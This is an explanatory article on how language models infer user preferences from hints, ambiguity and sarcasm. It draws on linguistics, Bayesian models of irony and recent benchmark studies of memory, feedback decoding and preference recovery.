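# How language models infer preferences from implicit, ambiguous and sarcastic user statements

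## What counts as an implicit, ambiguous or sarcastic signal

Preference inference means estimating what a user wants or likes from what they say and do in a dialogue. Large language models (LLMs), the systems that generate text for chatbots such as ChatGPT, do this whenever they tailor an answer to someone who has not said what length, tone or content they want. Some users make their preferences clear, but many express them through hints, choices, complaints or jokes, which the model has to interpret.

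Take a user who dislikes bulleted lists. The dislike can reach a chatbot in at least five ways:

1. The user states it: "I don't like bulleted lists. Write in paragraphs."
2. The user makes a choice. The chatbot offers one summary in bullets and one in prose, and the user replies, "I'll take the second."
3. The user complains about something else: "My manager's memos are all dots and fragments. I can never see how one point leads to the next."
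4. The user says something that could mean several things: "That's a lot of bullets."
5. The user says roughly the opposite: "Oh great, another bulleted list."

The first is an explicit preference, which the user states directly. The other four are implicit, so someone has to infer the preference from choices, remarks, tone or reported experience. The survey *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) makes about the same distinction and notes that explicit signals are informative but sparse.

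What people use chatbots for partly explains why. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used automated classifiers to sort about 1.1 million messages sent from consumer accounts between May 2024 and June 2025. About 49% of the messages were requests for information or advice, 40% were requests for a piece of work, and 11% expressed something without requesting anything. Only 1.9% concerned relationships and personal reflection. Two thirds of the writing requests were to rework text the user had supplied. These figures don't measure how often people state a preference, but they fit the account in *PERSONAMEM-V2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) that people mostly treat chatbots as tools and reveal their tastes incidentally, as when someone asks for help polishing an email that mentions what they eat.

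### Hints, ambiguity and sarcasm

The complaint about the manager's memos may involve implicature, the philosopher H. P. Grice's term for what a speaker conveys beyond the literal content of the words. In the first example of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* entry, Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party and she answers, "I have to work." She doesn't say she isn't going, but Alan infers it from his question, her words, and the background knowledge that going to a party isn't work.

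If the user grumbles about the memos just after the chatbot has produced a bulleted draft, the remark works like Barb's and conveys a verdict on the draft. If the user says the same thing while asking for help with a difficult manager, it probably isn't meant as a message about the chatbot's formatting, though it is still some evidence of taste, just weaker. The choice in the second example need not involve any implicature, since a person who picks the prose version may only want the summary. "Implicit preference" is therefore broader than implicature, because it covers both what people convey on purpose and what they reveal without meaning to.

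Conversational implicatures depend on context, and speakers can cancel them. Had Alan asked what Barb was doing that day, the same four words would have meant only that she was going to work. Barb could also have added that she might be able to leave early, and then she would not have implied a refusal. A user can likewise follow the complaint about memos with "though I don't mind it from you". A model that has inferred a preference from a hint should therefore hold it more loosely than one the user stated. (Strictly, Grice's term covers only statements, and people mostly type questions and instructions to chatbots. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats hints in those forms as similar in many important ways, and little in preference inference turns on the difference.)

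An ambiguous signal is a statement that fits two or more preferences, or that leaves open whose preference it is or when it applies. "That's a lot of bullets" could be a request for fewer points, a request for the same points in prose, or an impressed remark that asks for nothing. "My editor hates bullets" expresses a clear dislike but leaves preference ownership (whether the preference belongs to the user or to someone else) unclear. "No bullets this time" makes clear what the preference is and that it is the user's, but not whether it applies next time. Most implicit signals are ambiguous to some degree, so the categories overlap. The ambiguity matters in practice when the possible readings would lead to different answers.

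*iSarcasm* (Oprea and Magdy, 2019) defines sarcasm as a form of irony in which the literal and intended meanings differ, and the speaker uses the difference to express distance from some proposition, often with contempt. Sarcasm is hard to separate from neighbouring figures of speech. Oprea and Magdy asked Twitter users for sarcastic tweets of their own, and a linguist then sorted the 777 that survived checking. Only 324 were sarcasm in the narrow sense of contradicting the facts while criticising an addressee. Another 245 were irony without an obvious target, and the rest were satire, overstatement, rhetorical questions and understatement. The wide sense, which includes verbal irony generally, is more useful for preference inference because a model that takes the words at face value makes much the same mistake whether or not the user meant to be rude.

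In *Sarcasm in Conversational Action*, the philosopher Elisabeth Camp argues that sarcasm inverts meaning, but that different kinds of sarcasm invert different aspects of it. One of her examples, the question "How old did you say you were?", makes no literal claim to reverse. In "Oh great, another bulleted list", only "great" is inverted. The rest is literally true: there is a list, and there was at least one before it. The word "another" also suggests that the user is complaining partly about the repetition.

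Oprea and Magdy also separate intended sarcasm, which the author means, from perceived sarcasm, which the audience hears. A model inferring preferences needs to detect intended sarcasm. The two can differ considerably. When other people labelled the tweets, their labels matched the authors' own with an F-score of 0.616, where 1 is perfect. Those annotators were strangers reading short posts, whereas a chatbot can use the earlier conversation, including the list that provoked the remark. The figure therefore shows that sarcasm in general can be hard to recognise, but it is weak evidence of how well a model could do in a chat.

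### From the words to their use

Between a user's words and any effect they have, a system has to make two estimates and then a decision:

words → intended meaning → preference → use

The intended meaning of the sarcastic remark is something like "I'm annoyed that you did this again," which isn't yet a preference. A preference has content (what the user likes or dislikes), strength (how much it matters) and scope (which situations it covers), and the annoyance leaves all three largely unspecified.

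Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Natural Personalization*, whose test grades the ways of expressing a preference from explicit to implicit, also sort preferences by type, and their types show how much room there is. Applied to the example:

- A relative preference puts one thing above another: the user would rather have paragraphs than bullets.
- A negative preference rules one thing out: no bullets, but a table is fine.
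- An exclusive preference rules out everything else: paragraphs only.
- A positive preference has no aversion behind it: the user enjoys paragraphs and doesn't mind bullets.

A table would satisfy the second user and irritate the third, even though both could have typed the same sarcastic sentence.

The strength and scope of a preference are even harder to infer from a hint. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) uses a language model to turn explicit preferences into dialogues that only imply them, and instructs the model to strictly match the strength and scope of the original. This rule makes sense for a test, where each dialogue needs a right answer, but natural speech often won't meet it. "Oh great, another bulleted list" doesn't show whether the user wants prose for the next answer, for all work emails, or for good.

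In the last step, the system can use the preference in an answer, store it in a memory, or turn the remark into a training label. For answers, *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (2026) gives the model two options, "apply" and "suppress". The model should apply a preference that is relevant and appropriate to the current request, and suppress one that is irrelevant, inappropriate, or in conflict with the norms of the context or the user's actual intent. A user who dislikes bullet points and asks for a packing list presumably still wants a list. Answering in prose would be over-personalization, which means applying a known or inferred preference where the context rules it out.

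An error can enter at any of these steps. This is how each one might look to somebody who sees only the conversation:

| Step | What goes wrong | What an observer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Words to intended meaning | The model takes "great" as praise | A cheerful reply and another bulleted list |
| Intended meaning to preference (content) | The model notices the annoyance but blames the length | A shorter list, still in bullets |
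| Intended meaning to preference (strength) | The model takes a mild dislike for a ban | A comparison of ten laptops crammed into one paragraph |
| Intended meaning to preference (scope) | The model takes a complaint about one answer for a standing rule | Prose, weeks later, for a user who had no objection to bullets by then |
| Preference to use | The model has the preference right and fails to apply it | Another bulleted list |
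| Preference to use | The model has the preference right and applies it where it doesn't belong | A packing list in paragraphs |

The first and fifth rows end in nearly the same answer. If the model responds to the complaint with a bulleted list, it may have missed the sarcasm, or it may have understood and then fallen back on its usual format. Reading tone better would not fix the second problem. A good answer is also ambiguous, because a model that writes prose by default will please this user without inferring anything. Finding the faulty step requires checking an intermediate result, for example by asking the model what the user meant or by reading what it stored.

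### Where the inference happens

Three different parts of a chatbot system can make the inference, and a mistake lasts for a different length of time in each.

The chat model itself can infer the preference while it reads the conversation in its context, which is the text available to it when it writes an answer. Sarcasm is easiest to catch at this point because the context includes the list, the complaint and everything before them. Mistakes also do the least harm here, since a misreading produces one bad answer and the user can object in the next message.

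A memory system works over a longer span. It reads past conversations and writes a profile of the user for later ones. In the version that Jiang and colleagues train, the model goes through the history in chunks. After each chunk it rewrites a memory of about 2,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word):

M_i = f(C_i, M_{i−1})

Here C_i is the current chunk, M_{i−1} is the memory so far, and f is the language model. When the user later asks something, the model answers from only the final memory and the new question, without the original sentence. If the model took the sarcasm literally and wrote "likes bulleted lists", no later step can recover the tone and correct the entry, though the user may complain again or spot the entry, since this memory is plain readable text. Other designs, including one that Guo and colleagues test, keep the old messages and retrieve the relevant ones when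 a question comes in. The chat model then has another chance to interpret the remark correctly, if the search finds it.

The third place is training. Implicit feedback is a user's reaction to an answer, read as approval or disapproval without an explicit rating. A feedback decoder is a model that labels the reaction positive, neutral or negative. *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (Chen, Gul and colleagues, 2024) builds one by prompting a language model with the conversation, the action under review and what the user wrote next. Such a decoder can label a reaction negative without identifying what the user disliked, such as bullets. The label doesn't record the content, strength or scope of the preference, and it applies to the whole answer, including the parts the user had no objection to.

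A decoder could mistake sarcasm for praise. Chen and colleagues give "great!" as an example of direct approval, and the sarcastic complaint about bulleted lists contains the same word. They also list "not again" as a sign of frustration, which is close to what the user means, so a good decoder might well read the complaint correctly. But their users were guiding a model through a game of picking out abstract shapes, which is quite different from ordinary chat. In one of their training methods, a positive label earns a reward of 1 and a negative label a reward of −0.1. Before any further weighting, mistaking the complaint for praise would push the model towards bulleted lists ten times as hard as a correct reading would push it away.

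Cruder signals do worse on the sentence "Oh great, another bulleted list". *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) tried several proxies for the quality of a chatbot's message, including whether the user replied, and whether the reply had positive sentiment and at least five words. The sentence counts in the chatbot's favour on the first measure, whatever its tone, because it is a reply. It is also exactly five words long, so its result on the second measure depends on how the sentiment classifier scores "great".

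People don't find this kind of judgement easy either. Chatterji and colleagues took a sample from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with a third-party chatbot. Three annotators judged from the user's next message whether the user seemed satisfied with the chatbot's answer. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.13, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is full agreement. The annotators did not see the answer itself, which must have made the job harder, but a decoder trained on labels like these would still reproduce much of their disagreement.

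Inferred preferences are difficult to check with real users, because researchers rarely know what a person privately prefers. Many tests therefore measure preference recovery, which is whether a model can find a preference that researchers planted in a dialogue. A simulated user is a language model that plays a person with a preference fixed in advance. An LLM judge is a language model that scores another model's answers against written criteria. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025) uses both and lists their cost as a limitation, because each role needed a strong, expensive model to give reliable results. This restricted how many models and topics the test could cover.

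## Inferring a preference from a choice of words

Researchers who plant a preference in a dialogue start from the preference and write words to fit it. A model that reads the dialogue has to go the other way, from the words back to whatever preference could have produced them. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence comes in, sets out how to do that:

P(preference | words, context) ∝ P(words | preference, context) × P(preference | context)

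The vertical bar means "given" and ∝ means "is proportional to". To use the formula, one works out the right-hand side for every candidate preference, then scales the results so they add up to 1.

The likelihood is how often people with a given preference would say these words in this situation. The prior is how probable the preference was before the user said them, judging by earlier messages, the task and what people generally like. Multiplying the two and scaling the result gives the posterior, which is how probable the preference is given these words.

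Take "Oh great, another bulleted list" again, with purely illustrative numbers. Suppose users who like lists say it sincerely in 2% of the relevant turns (those where the chatbot has just produced another list), and users who dislike lists say it sarcastically in 3%. If the two kinds of user are equally probable beforehand, then:

P(dislikes | words) = (0.03 × 0.5) ÷ (0.03 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 0.5) = 0.60

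Only the ratio of the two rates matters. If both groups said the sentence a hundred times less often, the answer would still be 0.60.

Now suppose the user asked for prose earlier in the conversation, which raises the prior for dislike to 0.90. The same sentence then gives 0.93. A literal reader, who hardly expects sarcasm and so puts the second rate at 0.1%, gets very different results:

| Reader | Prior for "dislikes lists" | Assumed rate among users who dislike lists | Posterior for "dislikes lists" |
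|---|---|---|---|
| Expects sarcasm, no context | 0.50 | 3% | 0.60 |
| Expects sarcasm, earlier request for prose | 0.90 | 3% | 0.93 |
| Literal, no context | 0.50 | 0.1% | 0.05 |
| Literal, earlier request for prose | 0.90 | 0.1% | 0.31 |

The reader who expects sarcasm infers the dislike mostly from context. The remark multiplies the odds of dislike by 1.5, whereas the earlier request multiplies them by 9. The remark is weak evidence because a fan of lists is nearly as likely to make it as a critic. A critic would be much more likely than a fan to say "I'm sick of bullets", so that statement could outweigh a prior belief that the user likes lists.

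Context also affects the likelihood. If the chatbot has just ignored a request for prose, people who dislike lists have more reason to be sarcastic, so 3% is probably too low.

With no context, the literal reader assigns a probability of 0.95 to the user liking lists, and it still assigns 0.69 after the user has asked for prose. The prior probability of dislike would have to exceed about 0.95 for this reader to conclude correctly that the user dislikes lists. More context therefore helps a model that misjudges how people talk, but the model may need a lot of it.

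The example has only two candidate preferences, so it is much simpler than a real conversation. A fuller version would include users who mind the repetition but not the bullets. A memory that stored only the most probable preference would lose the probabilities of the others. The rates are also hard to estimate, because there is no obvious way to count how often people who dislike lists say this particular sentence. One alternative is to derive the likelihood from a theory of how speakers choose their words.

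### A speaker and a listener who reason about each other

Goodman and Frank, in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*, describe the best-known theory of this kind, the rational speech act framework. It has three layers:

1. A literal listener takes every utterance to be true.
2. A speaker chooses the utterance that would best inform that listener.
3. A pragmatic listener hears the utterance and uses Bayes' rule to work back to what such a speaker probably meant.

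The speaker in the second layer supplies the likelihood. The basic form of the theory can't account for sarcasm, because a speaker who wants a literal listener to know that a list is terrible has no reason to call it great.

Kao and Goodman (2015), in *Let's talk (ironically) about the weather*, solve this by giving the speaker a choice of aims. The speaker may want to convey a fact, or only some aspect of how they feel about it. Their pragmatic listener computes:

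L(s, A | u) ∝ P(s) × P(A | s) × Σ_q P(q) × S(u | s, A, q)

Here u is the utterance, s is the state of the world, A is the speaker's feeling about it, and q is the speaker's aim. S is the probability that a speaker with that aim would choose u. It rises with how much of the truth about q the literal listener would learn from u. What the literal listener would learn about anything else doesn't affect S. The listener doesn't know the speaker's aim, so the formula sums over the possible aims, weighted by how common each one is.

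Feelings in this model have two dimensions, valence (positive or negative) and arousal (strong or mild). "Terrible" and "great" have opposite valence, but both are associated with high arousal. A speaker who mainly wants to convey a strong feeling can use either word and let the listener infer from context whether the feeling is positive or negative.

A simplified version, again with illustrative numbers, shows how this produces a likelihood for sarcasm. Suppose users can call a list terrible, fine or great, and they feel strongly about terrible and great lists but not about fine ones. Half the time they want to convey their opinion of the list, and the other half they want to convey only that they feel strongly about it.

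- A user who finds the list great always says "great" to convey the opinion, and says it half the time to convey the strong feeling, because "terrible" would do equally well. That makes 75% overall.
- A user who finds the list terrible never says "great" to convey the opinion, but says it half the time to convey the strong feeling. That makes 25% overall.

If the user is equally likely beforehand to find the list great or terrible, the probability that they find it great is 0.75 once they call it "great". If the earlier conversation instead makes the probabilities 0.90 for terrible and 0.10 for great, the probability that they find it terrible after calling it "great" is (0.25 × 0.90) ÷ (0.25 × 0.90 + 0.75 × 0.10), which is also 0.75. Without the second aim, the 25% would fall to zero, and no context could produce the sarcastic reading.

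Kao and Goodman's own simulations follow the same pattern with the sentence "The weather is terrible". When the model included only valence, it read the sentence literally even if the weather was apparently amazing. Once they added arousal, it put much more weight on the ironic reading. In the same amazing weather, it took "The weather is ok" to mean that the weather was neutral, so it wasn't simply ignoring the words and relying on the context.

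They then compared the model with people. In a first experiment, 49 participants looked at nine pictures of sunny, cloudy, and rainy or snowy weather and judged how a person looking out at each scene would rate the weather and what she would feel. The model used these judgments as its priors. In a second experiment, 59 participants saw the same pictures, but the person also said that the weather was terrible, bad, ok, good or amazing. The participants judged how ironic the remark was, what she really thought of the weather, and how she felt. On a scale from 0 to 1, they rated the irony of "The weather is terrible" at an average of 0.90 with one sunny picture and 0.15 with one bad-weather picture.

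Kao and Goodman measured how closely several models matched these judgements across the 45 combinations of picture and adjective. The figures are correlations, where 1 is a perfect match:

| Model | Opinion of the weather | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words only, taken literally | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Context only, ignoring the words | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.49 |
| Words and context, with valence | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
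| Words and context, with valence and arousal | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.66 |

The context-only model, which ignored what the speaker said, did far better than the model that took her words literally, at least in judging her opinion and whether her feeling was positive (its valence). This fits the worked example about lists. Her words still helped, since the full model beat the context-only one on all three judgements, by the widest margin on arousal. The full model also came very close to people's judgements of valence, which matters most for telling praise from complaint.

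These correlations may slightly overstate the full model's accuracy, because Kao and Goodman chose three of its parameters to fit the same judgements. The weather is also an unusually easy subject, because everybody can see it and people largely agree on what counts as good weather. A chatbot has no comparable evidence about whether a user likes bullet points, so its prior would usually be flatter and its reading of the same kind of remark less certain.

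Kao and Goodman acknowledge that their model leaves out some uses of irony. Speakers often use irony to echo an earlier statement that turned out to be false, or a norm that someone has broken. On another theory, they are pretending to be the sort of person who would say such a thing. The model cannot represent how the word "another" in the complaint about lists refers back to earlier lists. Bergen (2019), in *Verbal Irony, Pretense, and the Common Ground*, proposes a version of the framework in which speakers pretend in order to communicate about what they and the listener already share.

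Spinoso-Di Piano, Austin and colleagues point out a more practical difficulty in *(RSA)²*: someone has to specify the possible feelings and aims for each new setting. Their model of a listener uses a literal reading of the words and a reversed one, weighting each by how likely the speaker is to be literal or ironic in that context. This saves work in preference inference because the model doesn't have to represent why the speaker chose irony, but it still needs a source for the weights.

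### Whether language models update this way

Language models learn from text written by people, including sarcasm, so they might pick up something like these likelihoods and priors without anyone programming them in. This is hard to check in ordinary conversation because nobody knows the correct posterior. *Can Language Models Perform Implicit Bayesian Inference over User Preference States?* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2024) uses an artificial task where a computer can calculate the posterior exactly. In the task, a model recommends flights to a user and has to learn the user's preferences as they interact. Google's Gemma 2 models did poorly compared with an optimal Bayesian program, and they did not improve as they received more information.

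*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025), a longer study by the same group, describes the task in full. In each of five rounds, the model sees three flights that differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. It recommends one, then learns which one the simulated user chose. The user never describes their preferences. Each user has a weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of the four features and picks the flight with the highest weighted sum. There are 5⁴ − 1 = 624 possible users, excluding the one who is indifferent to all four features.

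The optimal program, which the researchers call the Bayesian Assistant, begins by treating all 624 users as equally probable. After each choice it rules out the users who would have chosen differently, and it bases its next recommendation on the average of those who remain. After each round the researchers also tested every assistant on 100 new sets of three flights. The table gives the percentage of these sets on which each assistant picked the flight the user would choose; guessing would get 33%.

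| Assistant | After round 1 | After round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37 | 37 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40 | 42 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45 | 51 |
| Llama 3 70B | 45 | 58 |
| Human participants (on 48 of the users) | 39 | 47 |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on correct answers | 50 | 61 |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on the Bayesian Assistant's guesses | 57 | 76 |
| Bayesian Assistant | 58 | 81 |

Most of the untrained models learned little after the first choice, though Llama 3 70B improved by 13 points over the five rounds. Gemma 2 9B did no better when the researchers gave it 30 rounds or told it to reason step by step. All of these models date from 2024 or 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about current models.

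Part of the trouble was that Gemma didn't apply the user's preferences even when it had them roughly right. Qiu and colleagues asked Gemma to rate the preferences on a scale of 1 to 5 and had a separate program choose flights from the ratings. The program's accuracy was 48%, against 37% for Gemma's own recommendations. When they also gave Gemma the Bayesian Assistant's estimate of the preferences in words, the program's accuracy rose to 62%, but Gemma's own rose only to 38%.

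Training helped a good deal, but how much depended on which assistant Gemma learned from. The version trained on an assistant that always recommended the right flight scored 61%. The version trained on the Bayesian Assistant, which is often wrong in the early rounds because it hasn't seen enough choices yet, scored 76%.

One reason could be that nobody could work out the right answer in round one from the evidence, so a model trained to give it doesn't learn how to use evidence. Adding mistakes alone didn't help. When Qiu and colleagues changed the always-right assistant to recommend a random wrong flight 40% of the time, the model trained on it reached only 45%.

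The skill partly carried over to other tasks. Without further training, the version of Gemma trained to imitate the Bayesian Assistant scored 66% on choosing hotels, compared with 37% for the original. On a shopping task with real products, it scored 73%, compared with 54% for the original and 84% for a model trained directly on that task.

Real people were harder to predict. Qiu and colleagues had 500 participants state their preferences and then choose flights, and the choices didn't always match the statements. The untrained models did well with these users from the start but never improved. They attribute this to the models guessing based on what most people want. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* gives the example of assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option. A strong prior like this works for typical users but not unusual ones, and it can become stereotyping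 when it is based on who the user appears to be.

The trained language models did better than the Bayesian Assistant on these human users, probably because the Bayesian Assistant assigns zero likelihood to any choice that doesn't fit a preference. One careless click can therefore permanently rule out the user's true preference. A reader who takes sarcasm literally makes a milder form of the same mistake by setting a likelihood far too low.

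A model can imitate a Bayesian program without doing anything Bayesian inside, so Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) examined the two trained versions of Gemma in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*. The version trained on the Bayesian Assistant's guesses gave the same recommendation as the Bayesian Assistant 84% of the time, and the one trained on correct answers did so 69% of the time. Shuffling the first four rounds made no significant difference to either, as Bayesian inference requires when the order of the user's choices carries no information. Language models in general often fail this requirement. *Everything Is Prediction*, a review of machine learning as Bayesian inference, notes that their predictions depend on the order of the examples in a prompt.

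Tsvilodub and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that read information from a network's internal activity. The probes recovered estimates of the user's preferences from both models, but more accurately from the one trained on the Bayesian Assistant. The researchers then overwrote part of that activity with the pattern for a different preference and checked whether the recommendation changed when it should and stayed the same otherwise. The model trained on the Bayesian Assistant's guesses scored 0.77 on this test. The one trained on correct answers scored 0.52, close to chance, so it seems to have held information about the user that it hardly used in its recommendations.

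Feeding the recovered estimates into the explicit Bayesian formula supports this, improving on the second model's own recommendations by 9 percentage points but on the first model's by only 2. Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that the first model acts on its beliefs about as well as those beliefs allow, and that it differs from the Bayesian Assistant mainly in the quality of its beliefs. They do not call it a genuine Bayesian decision maker, partly because its beliefs are spread over many layers and words and it uses them only in part.

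In all the flight experiments, the model infers preferences from choices whose likelihood is known exactly. The experiments test whether a model can combine evidence. Because it never has to interpret a remark, they don't test whether it can work out what a hint or a sarcastic comment is evidence for.

### From choices back to words

*Where and What* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to what users say. It studies situated recommendation, where a customer and an assistant discuss items both can see, such as clothes in a virtual shop. In one example, the assistant suggests a pair of blue jeans. The customer agrees that the size is right but asks what else there is, and eventually takes some grey trousers. The customer doesn't mention colour or style when asking for other options, but would be less likely to ask if they wanted the jeans.

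Their system, SiPeR, turns this into a calculation they call Bayesian inverse inference:

1. A language model reduces the customer's message to a structured record of intent, attribute and value, such as a request for alternatives.
2. For each item in view, a second model estimates how probable that record would be if the customer wanted the item, and how probable if they didn't.
3. The system divides the first probability by the second, combines the result with those from earlier turns, and ranks the items.

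The division in the last step makes the same comparison as 3% against 2% in the lists example. A separate component determines whether the conversation should move to another part of the shop.

Lin and colleagues tested the system on two collections of shopping dialogues, SIMMC 2.1 and SCREEN. They measured how often the item it ranked first was the one the customer wanted. The complete system ranked the right item first in 38.75% of cases on SIMMC 2.1 and 39.41% on SCREEN. Without the Bayesian step, the figures fell to 31.88% and 33.96%.

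This shows what the inference contributes more clearly than the system's larger lead over a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL, an open model that scored 29.47% and 32.06%, because that model received only the current scene and half of the test dialogues required a move to a different one.

A gain of five to seven points is useful, but the top-ranked item was still wrong about three times in five. SCREEN's dialogues are also synthetic, so its customers may hint more regularly than real ones do. The method also needs a list of candidates to compare. A shop has a limited number of items in view, but nobody can list everything a chatbot user might prefer. Even in the shop, response time grew from about 0.8 to 2.9 seconds as the scene filled up.

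Sarcasm is a further problem because the ratio is calculated from the structured record, not the customer's own words. Lin and colleagues checked a sample of the records by hand and found 98.8% correct, but the sample consisted of shopping requests checked against a fixed set of categories. If the first step recorded "Oh great, another bulleted list" as a compliment, the later steps would treat it as evidence that the user likes lists.

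## Indirect statements and scattered clues

Chatbot users often leave clues to their tastes while talking about something else, unlike customers in a shopping dialogue, who are discussing what they want to buy. A preference may emerge only after several conversations. What a model has to infer depends on the form of the clue.

### Remarks, experiences and asides

A user who dislikes gym routines might ask how anyone drags themselves onto a treadmill every day. A model that takes this rhetorical question literally will explain how people stay motivated. To infer the preference, it has to interpret a question about other people as an expression of the user's own taste. It then has to determine whether the user dislikes just treadmills, gyms in general, or any repetitive exercise.

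Metaphors can also be ambiguous. A user who says a bulleted draft "reads like a fridge door" is comparing it to a surface covered in notes, and could mean that the draft is cluttered, that its points are too brief or that they don't connect.

Emotional remarks usually make clear whether the user likes something, but not what they like about it. RealPref, the test that sorts preferences into relative, negative, exclusive and positive ones, contains an example. To produce its dialogues, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Realistic Personalization*, gave a language model sample sentences that imply a preference for science fiction over art films. In one of them, the user has watched *Blade Runner 2049* about five times and isn't tired of it. That is strong evidence that the user likes the film and some evidence that they like science fiction, but hardly any evidence of how they feel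 about art films, which they may love too.

Users form other preferences through experience and reveal them over several conversations. In one RealPref dialogue, a user asks for advice on starting a gym routine and mentions getting bored easily. In a later conversation, the same user says they joined a flash mob dance on a whim and enjoyed it more than any gym session. A model has to connect the two conversations, notice their order, and give more weight to what the user enjoyed than to what the user planned. From the first conversation alone, it would probably conclude that the user wants to go to the gym.

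Users also reveal preferences incidentally during unrelated tasks. Someone might ask a chatbot to polish an email that declines a barbecue invitation because the writer has given up meat. The diet matters only if the user later asks for something like a recipe. The model then has to infer that the user wrote the email on their own behalf, that the diet is likely to last, and that it is relevant to the new request. The first inference would be wrong if the user were a secretary polishing a manager's email.

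### Replies without words

An eye-roll emoji in reply to a bulleted draft shows that the user is displeased but not why, so the model has to infer from context alone what the user would prefer.

Eo and Lim (2026), in *Unveiling the Limits of Large Language Models in Inferring Pragmatic Meaning*, tested how well models interpret indirect replies. They prepared 50 everyday situations in which one person speaks and another responds in four ways: with an indirect remark, silence, an emoji or a movement. In one, A asks B for help moving house, and B's indirect remark is that their legs hurt. Silence appears as three dots, and movements as descriptions in brackets.

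The model chooses among five interpretations of B's reply. The correct one states B's intention, for example that B is declining. The wrong ones include the opposite intention, a literal description of what B did, and a vague statement, for example that A asked a question and B didn't respond. The table shows the proportion of correct answers for some of the larger models.

| | Indirect remark | Reply without words |
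|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.82 | 0.46 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.94 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.96 | 0.70 |
| o3 | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| Human participants | 0.99 | 0.91 |

The models did worst on silence, averaging 0.45, compared with 0.51 on emoji and 0.67 on movements. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

Eo and Lim examined three models' errors behind these scores and found that more than half were vague statements, while only 11 to 23% were misinterpretations, such as mistaking a refusal for consent. The three models got about 42% of the wordless replies wrong on average, so they misinterpreted roughly 5 to 10% of all the wordless replies. A model that makes errors like these would more often miss a user's preference than invert it.

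A few solved examples in the prompt helped the larger models, especially o3. Asking for step-by-step reasoning had mixed effects and lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by more than 0.3.

The instructions also told the models to assume that both people were engaging faithfully in the conversation. Accuracy fell without that sentence in all four models that Eo and Lim tried. Real chatbots can't rely on that assumption. Silence after a friend's request for help is usually meaningful, but a chatbot user who stops replying may be satisfied, busy or annoyed. The results apply more readily to emoji, since people send them to chatbots. But even with emoji, the study tests whether a model understands one person's intention in one exchange, not whether it can infer a lasting preference.

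### From direct statements to hints

RealPref compares statements with hints by expressing the same preference in different ways. It has 100 fictional users, each based on a one-sentence description. GPT-4.1 wrote their profiles, life histories and conversations. Each user has ten original preferences and three more that follow from them, for a total of 1,300. Guo and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to avoid commonplace preferences, such as disliking fast food, because a model could satisfy those without reading anything.

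Every original preference comes in four versions. For the user who dislikes gym routines, they are:

1. **Direct statement:** the user says in a single message that they avoid gym workouts and prefer activities like dancing.
2. **Contextualised mention:** the user asks about cheap weekend activities and states the preference later in the conversation.
3. **Stylistic expression:** the user implies the preference through a rhetorical question, metaphor, contrast or emotional remark, without using words such as "like" or "prefer".
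4. **Experience feedback:** the user reveals the preference over two or three conversations, none of which should be enough on its own.

A user's own conversations total only 2,000 or 3,000 tokens, so Guo and colleagues lengthened the history with unrelated ones. At the end, the user asks a question such as how to stay active. A model that doesn't know the preference would probably suggest the gym. An LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4, rates the answer from 1 to 5 on three things: whether it shows awareness of the preference, whether its suggestions fit, and whether it is useful.

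Some of the implicit versions aren't very implicit, because GPT-4.1 had to avoid certain words but could still write close equivalents. In the sample dialogue for stylistic expression, the user would "rather" laugh while following someone's footwork than count reps at the gym. Real users may give a model much less evidence of their preferences.

Guo and colleagues tested seven models released between 2024 and 2026. With a history of 37,000 tokens, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini did best on direct statements, worse on contextualised mentions and worst on both kinds of hint. These differences were statistically significant on all three ratings. The two kinds of hint did not differ significantly by the same criterion, so there is no clear evidence that combining several conversations was harder than interpreting a rhetorical question.

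DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite also did best on direct statements, but they did not do significantly better on contextualised mentions, which are still explicit, than on hints. They apparently start to have difficulty when the preference is only one part of a longer exchange, even if the user states it plainly.

Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-235B did not perform significantly worse when preferences were implicit rather than explicit. Guo and colleagues suggest that the wording of a preference matters little to these models because they don't actively look for preferences in the history when they write an answer. The result therefore probably doesn't mean that they are good at understanding hints.

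A smaller experiment with Qwen3-235B may partly explain why hints are difficult. Guo and colleagues gave the model a history of 142,000 tokens and one of two forms of help. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) searches the history for the five exchanges most similar to the user's question. Mem0, a memory system, uses a language model to extract and condense information from the conversations. The figures are ratings out of 5 for awareness of the preference.

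| Help | Direct statement | Stylistic expression | Experience feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAG | 4.45 | 3.89 | 3.70 |
| Mem0 | 4.48 | 4.22 | 4.29 |

The rating was 0.75 lower with RAG when users revealed a preference through experience feedback instead of a direct statement, but only 0.18 lower with Mem0. A question about staying active resembles a statement about exercise more than a story about a flash mob, so a search for similar text can easily miss the story. Mem0 can store a summary of what the story reveals, which is easier to match to the question.

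However, Mem0 used GPT-5 mini for extraction, and GPT-5 mini followed preferences much better than Qwen3-235B elsewhere in the study. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the benefit came from storing an interpretation and how much came from having a better model make it.

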